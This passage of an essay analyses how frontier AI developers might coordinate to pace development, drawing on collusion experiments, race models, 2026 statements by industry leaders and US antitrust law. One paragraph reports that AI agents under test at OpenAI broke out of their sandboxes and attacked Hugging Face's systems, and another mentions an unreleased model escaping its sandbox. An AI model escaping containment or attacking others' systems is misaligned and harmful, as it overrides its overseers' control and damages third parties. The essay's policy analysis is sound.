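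*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), by Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann, came closer to how firms behave. Participants ran competing firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. The firms sold an identical product, so the cheapest seller took the market. Some groups could exchange typed messages and others could not. Communication raised profits in markets of every size, most of all in medium-sized ones. Pairs often kept prices up without communicating, while the largest groups had trouble doing so even when they could communicate. Firms also kept colluding after the researchers turned messaging off.

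The Frontier Model Forum's six member firms fall in the middle of that range, where talk helped most. But it helped the firms studied to overcharge their customers. A meeting that lets AI developers coordinate on safety would also let them coordinate on prices, which is why such meetings are a concern under competition law.

### What the sugar refiners talked about

Experiments end after an hour or two, so they show little about what rivals discuss once they have an agreement. Genesove and Mullin answered that question for one industry in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), using detailed notes of the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings. The Institute was a cartel of American sugar refiners that operated from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936.

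The Institute standardised the way refiners did business, which made secret discounts harder to hide, but it did not fix prices or output. The written rules could not cover everything, so refiners spent much of their meetings interpreting them and adapting them to unforeseen cases. Refiners also used the meetings to explain in advance actions that might look like cheating, which kept the others from retaliating by mistake. When a refiner was suspected of cheating, the members discussed whether it had.

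Genesove and Mullin found that some refiners cheated from time to time, although under standard theories of collusion the threat of a price war should prevent cheating altogether. The other refiners retaliated only mildly, and the agreement survived. Talking allowed members to tell a breach from a misunderstanding and to keep their response in proportion, a benefit that the payoff tables leave out.

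AI developers would need agreed definitions at least as much as sugar sellers. A discount on sugar is simple to define once somebody finds it. It is much harder to say when a training run begins, whether a model "advances the frontier", or whether an alignment experiment has also made the model more capable. Two developers could sign the same sentence about pacing and each honestly think the other had broken it within a month. A first meeting that produces definitions and a date for the next meeting may do more for an agreement than one that produces a joint statement.

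The refiners, though, met every week in a business that changed slowly, and a refiner that lost some sales to a cheat could win them back. AI developers near the end of a short race may not have another meeting at which to raise a violation.

### What to disclose

Rivals have to reveal something about their positions to compare them, and some disclosures could make the race more dangerous, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

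The result is easy to derive for two teams if each cares only about winning safely itself and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

- If neither team knows even its own capability, cutting safety buys only a small improvement in its chances. Both choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each knows only its own capability, it sets safety at half that number. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent.
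- If each knows both capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead. When it is 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because anything higher would let the other team overtake it by dropping safety altogether. When it is 1 or more ahead, it can be fully safe. Averaged over all the possible leads, the risk is 42 per cent.

Knowledge raises the risk in this model because teams so often learn that the race is close. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager separated two effects. Teams cut safety when they learn that the race is close, but if they learn that one team is far ahead, the leader can relax and the laggard has a reason to stop competing. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. The model by Armstrong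 and colleagues makes the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

A team that is far ahead could therefore make everyone safer by revealing its position, but two closely matched teams might do better not to know each other's. American frontier developers already know roughly where they stand, because they sell their models and outsiders test them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that they are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So they already know that the race is close, which is the information that does the most harm in the model.

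The work inside the laboratories remains hidden. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, pointed out that the models in the laboratories are a generation ahead of those on sale. A developer that told its rivals about an unreleased breakthrough could set off the race it hoped to prevent. But a developer that hides everything leaves its rivals to imagine the worst, which in a stag hunt also gives them a reason to race.

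This suggests sharing other things first, such as evidence about danger, which can raise a rival's estimate of the shared loss and so move the race from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Vonk, investigators counted about 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to itself, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. A carefully written report of such an incident can show a rival how badly things might go without showing it how to build a stronger model.

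Safety methods are another good candidate, since easier precautions narrow the gap in speed between safe and unsafe development. It is harder for companies to discuss how much a delay would hurt them. A company that admits that six weeks would do it little harm invites the others to ask it to go first, while one that says six weeks would be ruinous reveals that it will be tempted to cheat. Both have reason to distort their answers, so a figure that a company volunteers is less reliable than one that somebody has checked.

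### The employees' statement of July 2026

The public talks of 2026 began among staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, called for the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to deliberately slow automated AI research.

The signatories addressed a request to a government and did not commit to anything themselves, including slowing down. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. A company that intended to race could have let its staff sign without changing its plans.

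But the signatories made the statement more informative than an ordinary petition. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Cooperation in a stag hunt requires something like this. Two developers may each privately prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither knows that the other prefers it too. A public list of signatories that includes senior people from several rivals removes some of that doubt.

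It may also have made later retreats a little more difficult. Frontier developers compete hard for researchers, and a company that openly abandoned restraint would have to explain itself to staff who had signed. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### The exchange of September 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been privately discussing a standards body for the industry before the chief executives spoke publicly, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Amodei's essay followed on Saturday, 12 September, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with access like that of employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

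As Amodei himself said, only the first step was a commitment that did not depend on what rivals did. The second was an invitation to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Anthropic could not carry this out alone, and some of the coordination would need the government's help.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026): "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That sentence didn't commit OpenAI to anything. In the next, Altman called the evaluators a great idea and added that "we will do the same". Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had kept this promise, though he gave no date or terms.

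*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Constantin counted two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had publicly made a common commitment by the end of the exchange. Musk and Hassabis agreed in principle, which a company can do whether or not it intends to slow down.

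Agreement in principle also hid real differences. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in July Amodei had wanted a federal agency that could block releases, Hassabis had wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman had wanted a US-led international forum. People who all want an agreement can still fail to reach one if each holds out for a different version.

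Two days later, Altman said more specifically that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", meaning reasoned arguments that a plan is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Because this claim described current practice, it was easier to prove false than a wish about the future. OpenAI also said that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts, ABC News reported. Postponing a share sale can be costly, but companies do it for many reasons, and a rival cannot tell how much of the delay is due to safety.

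The clearest conditional offer came from a market-leading AI company, which Lawfare quotes as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Unlike a plain promise, such an offer can prevent one developer from racing while the other holds back, provided that both developers in a prisoner's dilemma make it and each can reliably see what the other does. The remaining outcomes are mutual restraint, worth 6 to each, and mutual racing, worth 5 to each, so both prefer restraint. The offer therefore depends mainly on verification, though the word "expect" also leaves the company room to change its mind.

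### Reading the motives of whoever speaks first

Sceptics made Aumann's objection in plainer language. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the call to slow down came from the company in the lead. A leader gains if the others slow down, whatever it plans to do itself. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf argued that a chief executive's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be made to coincide, so others should not rely on the concerns, but he did not accuse Amodei of lying.

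The objection is a fair response to the essay's words, but it is weaker against the essay's first step, letting outside evaluators into the company's offices. A leader that only wanted its rivals to slow down had no need to do that. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the evaluators had begun work by late November. Admitting evaluators does not slow a company down much, but it makes a later promise to slow down easier to believe. In September, that promise had not yet been made.

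In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, Lotz reported. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" given how close the race is. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh.

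These are better signals than anything said in September, because a company that wanted only to win would avoid most of them. But their strength is hard to judge, because a developer might delay a training run to protect its weights from thieves purely out of self-interest. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors reward such gestures, an insincere company could afford them too.

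Anthropic's 14-day wait is short. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and he described Anthropic's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models lay between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which would slow the race very little. The wait makes more sense as an opening move, because a rival can match it without losing much time, and if one does, both can try a longer wait.

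| Statement or action | Kind |
|---|---|
| Employees ask the US government for tools to pace AI research (July) | Cheap talk, with some value as common knowledge |
| Amodei promises to admit outside evaluators (September) | Commitment, and under way by November |
| Amodei proposes common standards and limits on speed (September) | Invitation that depends on rivals and governments |
| Altman agrees on the need for pacing (September) | Cheap talk |
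| Altman promises to admit evaluators too (September) | Commitment without a date or terms |
| Musk and Hassabis agree (September) | Cheap talk |
| A leading company would slow down if others verifiably did | Conditional offer |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks (November) | Costly action, which Anthropic can end when it likes |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next (November) | Commitment, but an experimental one |

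Amodei says he also relies on a slower kind of signal. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. The signal could be credible because losing a good researcher hurts a company. But candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that rivals could get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates who repeat the expected praise are harmless mimics, but they too make the signal less reliable.

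Amodei and Altman also differed on what the companies could do next. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both may be right about different steps. A company can write safety cases on its own, but two competitors that agree on how fast to train their models are restricting competition.

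## Keeping the talks within competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, rests on the idea that customers do best when rivals decide separately what to make, how much to make, and when to sell it. If two bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, which lawyers call an output restriction, they can charge more for each one. An agreement among AI developers to train more slowly has the same form, because customers get fewer or weaker models than they would have had under competition. This can harm subscribers even if their monthly fee stays the same.

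Agreements to slow research can also break the law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing exhaust controls. The car makers had presented their joint work as an effort to reduce smog, but the department alleged that it had delayed the controls. The companies settled without a trial.

### When courts will listen to a justification

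Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains trade a little, so courts usually apply the rule of reason, asking whether an agreement helps competition more than it harms it. They skip this step for a few kinds of agreement that nearly always harm competition, typically price-fixing and output restrictions between direct competitors, and treat them as illegal per se (in themselves).

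Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal agreement to pause could fall into the per se category. The developers could then lose no matter how much evidence they presented that their models were dangerous.

A plaintiff still has to prove that the companies had an agreement. A developer that pauses alone has not made one, even if it hopes others will follow. But Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as verification and consequences for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists. Even an offer to slow down if others do carries some risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had never exchanged formal promises. Each had received the same invitation to act together, knew the others had received it, and went along.

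Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so a one-in-three chance of losing such a case costs a company as much, on average, as paying for the harm in full. This liability can turn the stag hunt described earlier into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a developer gets 6 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing against a restrained rival. If restraint by agreement brings each developer an expected legal bill of more than 1, which a developer that races avoids, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

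An unlawful agreement is also hard to sustain. Courts will not enforce it, so a developer could not collect a penalty its rivals had agreed to pay for cheating. The Justice Department offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess, which would give each party to a secret pact a reason to report the others.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that barred its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous for its industry.

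The ruling leaves room for safety measures that improve competition. A shared test, for example, can help buyers compare products they couldn't examine themselves. A pause is much harder to defend this way because its purpose is to stop companies from competing on speed.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since most of the people on a bridge when it collapses never hired the engineer. AI developers would have to argue that the scale of the danger makes their case different, and they could not count on a court to agree.

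### From incident reports to a cap on training

Some kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk than others. The ranking below applies the principles above to US law, though a group's own lawyers might rank some kinds differently.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What a careful group discusses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Low | What went wrong, how the developer noticed, what fixed it | Lost revenue, customers' names, launch plans for the model |
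| Common test standards | Low to moderate | Test methods, what counts as a dangerous result | Which newcomers would fail, any plan to boycott them |
| Shared auditors | Moderate | Auditors' qualifications, access and duty of secrecy | Rivals' schedules, any promise to stop when another company fails |
| Release dates | High | Evidence of a hazard, how long a technical repair takes | Who will launch when, how long everyone should wait |
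| A joint cap on training | Highest | A proposal for the government to impose a cap | Any limit that the companies would adopt among themselves |

A full account of how an unreleased model escaped its sandbox would reveal to rivals that the model exists and roughly what it can do. A careful developer removes such details, or has a third party remove them, before sharing the report. Fear of competition law may already have limited more ambitious work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation that covered only publicly released models. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites this evaluation and a suggestion that antitrust concerns may be holding back work on unreleased models. The two companies had other reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves, so this is only weak evidence of how much the law deters such work.

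Test standards become legally risky when established companies use them to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members recruited to vote against allowing plastic conduit in a national fire safety code. They won by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court let the verdict against them stand. AI developers would face less legal risk if newcomers, customers and independent scientists could vote on a test, and if nobody had to adopt it.

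The legal risk of sharing auditors depends on what happens after a model fails a test. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability should stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger had been investigated and reduced. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and large if they all sign an agreement to stop. Separate contracts with one auditor that triggers the pauses are easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another company's work. A cautious group would have the auditor publish its findings and let each developer decide what to do. This carries less legal risk, but developers have no assurance that their rivals will stop too.

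Release dates are sensitive because competitors are supposed to set them separately. Developers can still borrow a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw agree to keep the details private until the maker has fixed it. This delays publication of the flaw but leaves each company free to launch when it likes.

Developers that want a joint cap on training runs can lobby together for a law that imposes one on every developer. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected competitors that jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. But the developers could not safely agree among themselves to follow the same cap while they waited for the law.

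### The dispute of 2026

The government had signalled its unease well before the public calls for pacing. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Some senators were more sympathetic. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill.

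On 12 September, Amodei requested a narrow waiver that would cover "certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government would not have to join. Altman saw no need to wait for the waiver but welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Three days later, Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. He argued that regulation could keep newcomers out and that an exemption would then let the established companies work together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was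 giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed, largely through the public exchange of 12 September, that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". They trace the coordination to the employees' statement of July and argue that the slowdown makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

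The chief executives promised one another very little, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder. Altman agreed on the need for pacing, but this did not commit him to anything. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has needed facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by several companies is not enough. The defendants can say that they only expressed similar opinions in public. The plaintiffs can reply that an invitation followed by acceptance is enough, as it was for the film distributors, and may point to Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run. Anthropic can answer that it had its own reasons for the delay, such as protecting the model's weights. Federal class actions often take many months to reach a first ruling on whether they can proceed.

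The Trump administration has called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the leading companies from challengers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had called his waiver narrow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, Huamani reported.

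### Is safety a cover for a cartel?

Critics outside government have made the same charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that a defensive coalition around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could become a front for an illegal cartel.

Developers have a commercial motive to seek permission to coordinate, since a pause would protect the leader's position and talks could help the companies overcharge. Making an agreement public does not remove this concern, because a public agreement can still harm customers. But the motive does not prove that a request is made for commercial gain, since a developer that sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for much the same permission.

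The terms of an agreement are better evidence of its purpose than the speeches made about it. A pause looks like a safety measure if it is tied to a specific hazard and ends once the developers have dealt with it, but more like a cartel if it has no stated hazard and no end date, especially if it binds newcomers more tightly than the leaders. Members would also raise suspicion if they discussed prices or opposed letting outsiders examine the evidence of danger.

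### What companies can already do

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. According to ProMarket, most requests concern joint ventures or sharing business information. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. Either can reassure the company about the agency that issued it, but neither prevents a lawsuit by a state attorney general or by customers, such as the subscribers who sued in September.

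Developers can also work through a standards body, such as the one three of them are planning. A 2004 law reduces the damages that a registered standards organisation might have to pay, but it does not do the same for the companies taking part.

A registered research venture gives its members more legal protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time can be liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could use such a venture to build better safety tests together, but not to agree on a pause, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has asked the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they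 limit themselves to work such as research, testing and validation.

Miller concluded in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more collective safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver. That seems right for incident reports, tests and audits, and it supports Altman's view that companies can start now. But none of these routes reliably protects an agreement on how fast to train.

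### An exemption, guidance or neither

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of competition experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

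Guidance would fill a gap. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the previous administration without replacing them, as CEI, a free-market research group, complained. They have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Officials can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a statute, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. But agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and one member of the Chamber of Commerce panel doubted that, after the *Professional Engineers* case, they could lawfully balance harm to competition against safety at all.

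The argument for an exemption is that only legislation can protect companies from private lawsuits as well as from the agencies. Lawfare had suggested in March modelling one on the protection that companies already have when they share information about cyber threats. In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which goes further than that. It would protect two activities:

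- Companies could exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and theft by hostile states.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they had in mind and how far the restriction would go.

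The bill would not give companies blanket immunity. A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult for a developer whose share price rose when it announced a delay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

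*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work. But the bill's safeguards have gaps. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a pause but would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. The bill states that its protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it does not state the same for agreements to delay. Publishing a summary of each notice and setting an expiry date for each pause would make it harder to hide a cartel behind the exemption.

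For a joint pause, guidance is probably too weak and an exemption would need tighter limits than the bill provides. A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given level of danger would remove the legal problem because, as Felstead points out, the companies would be obeying the law and would not need permission to agree.

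## Deciding whether companies or governments write the rules

A law that bound every developer would remove the antitrust problem, but it would help only if it demanded the right precautions and companies followed it. Researchers who compared rules that people make for themselves with rules imposed by an authority have mostly found that the self-made rules work better. AI developers meet only some of the conditions that produced those results.

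### One global institution or many local ones

*A Bottom-Up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) presents a model designed with climate agreements in mind. It is a population game in which players meet in small groups, and each group faces its own disaster.

1. Every player starts with the same endowment.
2. A cooperator gives up part of it to prevent the disaster, and a defector gives nothing. A punisher gives as much as a cooperator and also pays a small tax towards an institution that fines defectors.
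3. If enough members of the group contribute, everyone in it keeps what they have left. If too few do, they all lose it with probability r.
4. The institution exists only if enough players pay the tax. A local institution needs a set number of punishers in the group and fines only that group's defectors. A global one needs a set number in the whole population and fines defectors everywhere.
5. Players then tend to copy those who earned more.

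Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local institutions led to widespread cooperation, mostly when players thought the risk was low, which is when cooperation is hardest to start. A global institution brought "at best, marginal improvements".

An example with invented numbers shows why. The endowment is 1, the contribution 0.1, the tax 0.03, the fine 0.3 and the risk 0.2. Groups have four members, three of whom must contribute. An institution needs a quarter of the players to pay for it, which means one punisher in a group of four or 25 in a population of 100. The table gives a punisher's average earnings minus a defector's, in a large population of only those two types.

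| Share of punishers | Local institutions | Global institution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| 10% | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| 20% | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| 30% | +0.10 | +0.21 |

Under local institutions, even the first few punishers hurt the defectors they meet, so the punishers' disadvantage shrinks as their share grows and disappears at about 15 per cent. Under a global institution, punishers pay the tax and get almost nothing for it until their share reaches 25 per cent. Beyond that point the global institution works better, because no defector escapes the fine. But it is hard to keep, because a cooperator who skips the tax always earns 0.03 more than a punisher, and imitation slowly reduces the punishers' share. Once that share falls below 25 per cent, the global institution disappears for everyone at once, while a local one survives wherever a group still has a punisher.

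This result doesn't support a general argument against regulation, though people sometimes cite it as one. The global institution in the model depends on volunteers for its money, so it is more like a treaty organisation than a government. A legislature can tax and compel, so it does not have to wait for the twenty-fifth volunteer. The model therefore illustrates the risk of holding out for one worldwide agreement, and applies much less to a national law.

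Two other features of the model fit AI badly. In the model, each group's disaster stays inside the group, so a careful group is safe whatever the others do, whereas careful AI developers would also be harmed by a catastrophe that a reckless one caused. The model's population is also large, while a quarter of six frontier developers rounds up to two companies, so the "global" institution would be nearly as easy to start as a local one.

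*Coalition-Structured Governance Improves Cooperation to Provide Public Goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam, Levin and Pacheco, 2020) deals with the harder case in which outsiders share the benefits. Its model has no enforcement, and players do not know in advance what their contributions will yield. Cooperation tends to fail when all players belong to one coalition, because everyone gets the same return and those who contribute nothing end up better off than those who contribute. Cooperation is higher when players belong to several overlapping coalitions, because they can compare different levels of contribution and notice that contributing benefits them. This result held under varied assumptions about how far outsiders could be excluded and how returns grew with contributions.

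For AI developers, this suggests starting with several modest agreements that have different members, such as one on incident reports and another on protecting model weights, instead of a single agreement on everything. But the comparison is only between voluntary arrangements, so developers may cooperate more than they would in a failing coalition and still fall well short of what safety requires.

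### Rules that people choose

*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which 84 participants chose between two communities, one with sanctions and one without, at the start of each of 30 rounds. Each player then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into their community's common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent, and the community's members shared it equally. In the community with sanctions, members could then spend tokens to punish or reward each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

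At first only about a third of the players chose the community with sanctions. They could see what everyone in both communities earned, and by the end more than 90 per cent had chosen it. Contributions there rose to nearly the full 20 tokens, while those in the other community fell to almost nothing. Many players who had been free riding began to contribute as soon as they moved.

*From Firms to Computation*, Harré's 2025 paper on AI governance and institutions, uses the Price equation, which can help explain such results. The equation splits the change in a population's average performance into a part due to selection between groups and a part due to selection within them. Competition between groups often rewards cooperation, even though members may gain by acting selfishly within their own group. In the experiment, people could move to the group that did better, so competition between groups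 outweighed competition within them.

That mobility is also the main reason for caution in applying the result to AI. Players who stayed in the community without sanctions got nothing from the other community's pot, but a developer that stays outside a safety agreement still benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe, so it has less reason to join. In the early votes, most people avoided penalties they had not yet seen work, and companies may do the same when they first design an agreement.

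Everyone in that experiment chose their rules, so it cannot show whether the same rules would have worked as well if imposed. Comparing groups that vote for a rule with groups that have it forced on them would not settle this, because the groups that vote for it contain more people who would have cooperated anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*.

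The participants, in groups of four, first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. The group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 to 48. A computer decided at random whether the majority vote would count. If it did not, the computer chose at random whether to introduce the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided this, then played ten more rounds.

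In the first round after the change, about 72 per cent of players cooperated if their group had voted the fine in, and about 50 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Some of that gap arose because the groups that chose the fine contained more willing cooperators, but the random step let the researchers compare players who had cast the same vote. Among those who had voted for the fine, about 82 per cent cooperated when the vote brought it in and about 58 per cent when the computer did. These players were similar and faced identical payoffs, so introducing the fine by vote itself increased cooperation.

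The payoffs help explain why. The fine turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a player whose partner cooperates gets 50 by cooperating and 48 by defecting. But a player whose partner defects still gets only 10 by cooperating, compared with 40 by defecting, so a player must be about 94 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating has the higher expected payoff. A successful vote reassures players by showing that most of the group wanted the fine, whereas they learn nothing about each other's intentions when the computer imposes it.

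Companies that sign an agreement they could have declined may reassure each other in the same way. But the fine was equally large and certain in both versions of the experiment, so the result supports letting companies choose a rule with real penalties. It gives no reason to think that a weak rule companies chose would work better than a strong one they did not choose.

### What companies would leave out

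The strongest reason to let governments write the rules is that most of the people at risk have no say in what the companies agree to. Suppose a month of extra testing would reduce the chance of a disaster from 5 per cent to 3, and that a disaster would cost the developers 100 and everyone else 900. The testing is worth 2 to the developers and 20 to society as a whole. If it costs the developers 5, they will all agree to leave it out, even if none of them would free ride or break a promise. The public would then be worse off than under a law that required the test.

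An experiment cannot detect this problem if the players are the only people affected. That was the case in both laboratory studies, so a rule that was good for the group was good for everyone. In the AI industry, by contrast, the costs of unsafe decisions are "borne by the American people", according to Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes. He saw legal liability and regulation, along with a change in the dynamics of the race, as the only remedy.

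Companies can also weaken a rule by narrowing its scope. Where the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than each developer's most advanced one at the time, so they did not cover products already on sale. There may have been good practical reasons for this, but a government free to set the scope itself would have had less reason to exempt existing products.

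Voluntary rules also cover only the developers that agree to them. In the race model described earlier, one unsafe developer can take the whole prize from its careful rivals, and the developer most likely to do that is also the least likely to sign. A law applies to that developer whether or not it agrees. Even a company that wants to be careful may prefer a law, because the law slows its rivals too and spares it from explaining the delay to investors.

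Rules that the leading developers write may be too strict for the others. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has his own interests in the dispute. Still, a test that a leader can easily afford could keep a newcomer out, and the leader has no reason to look for a cheaper one.

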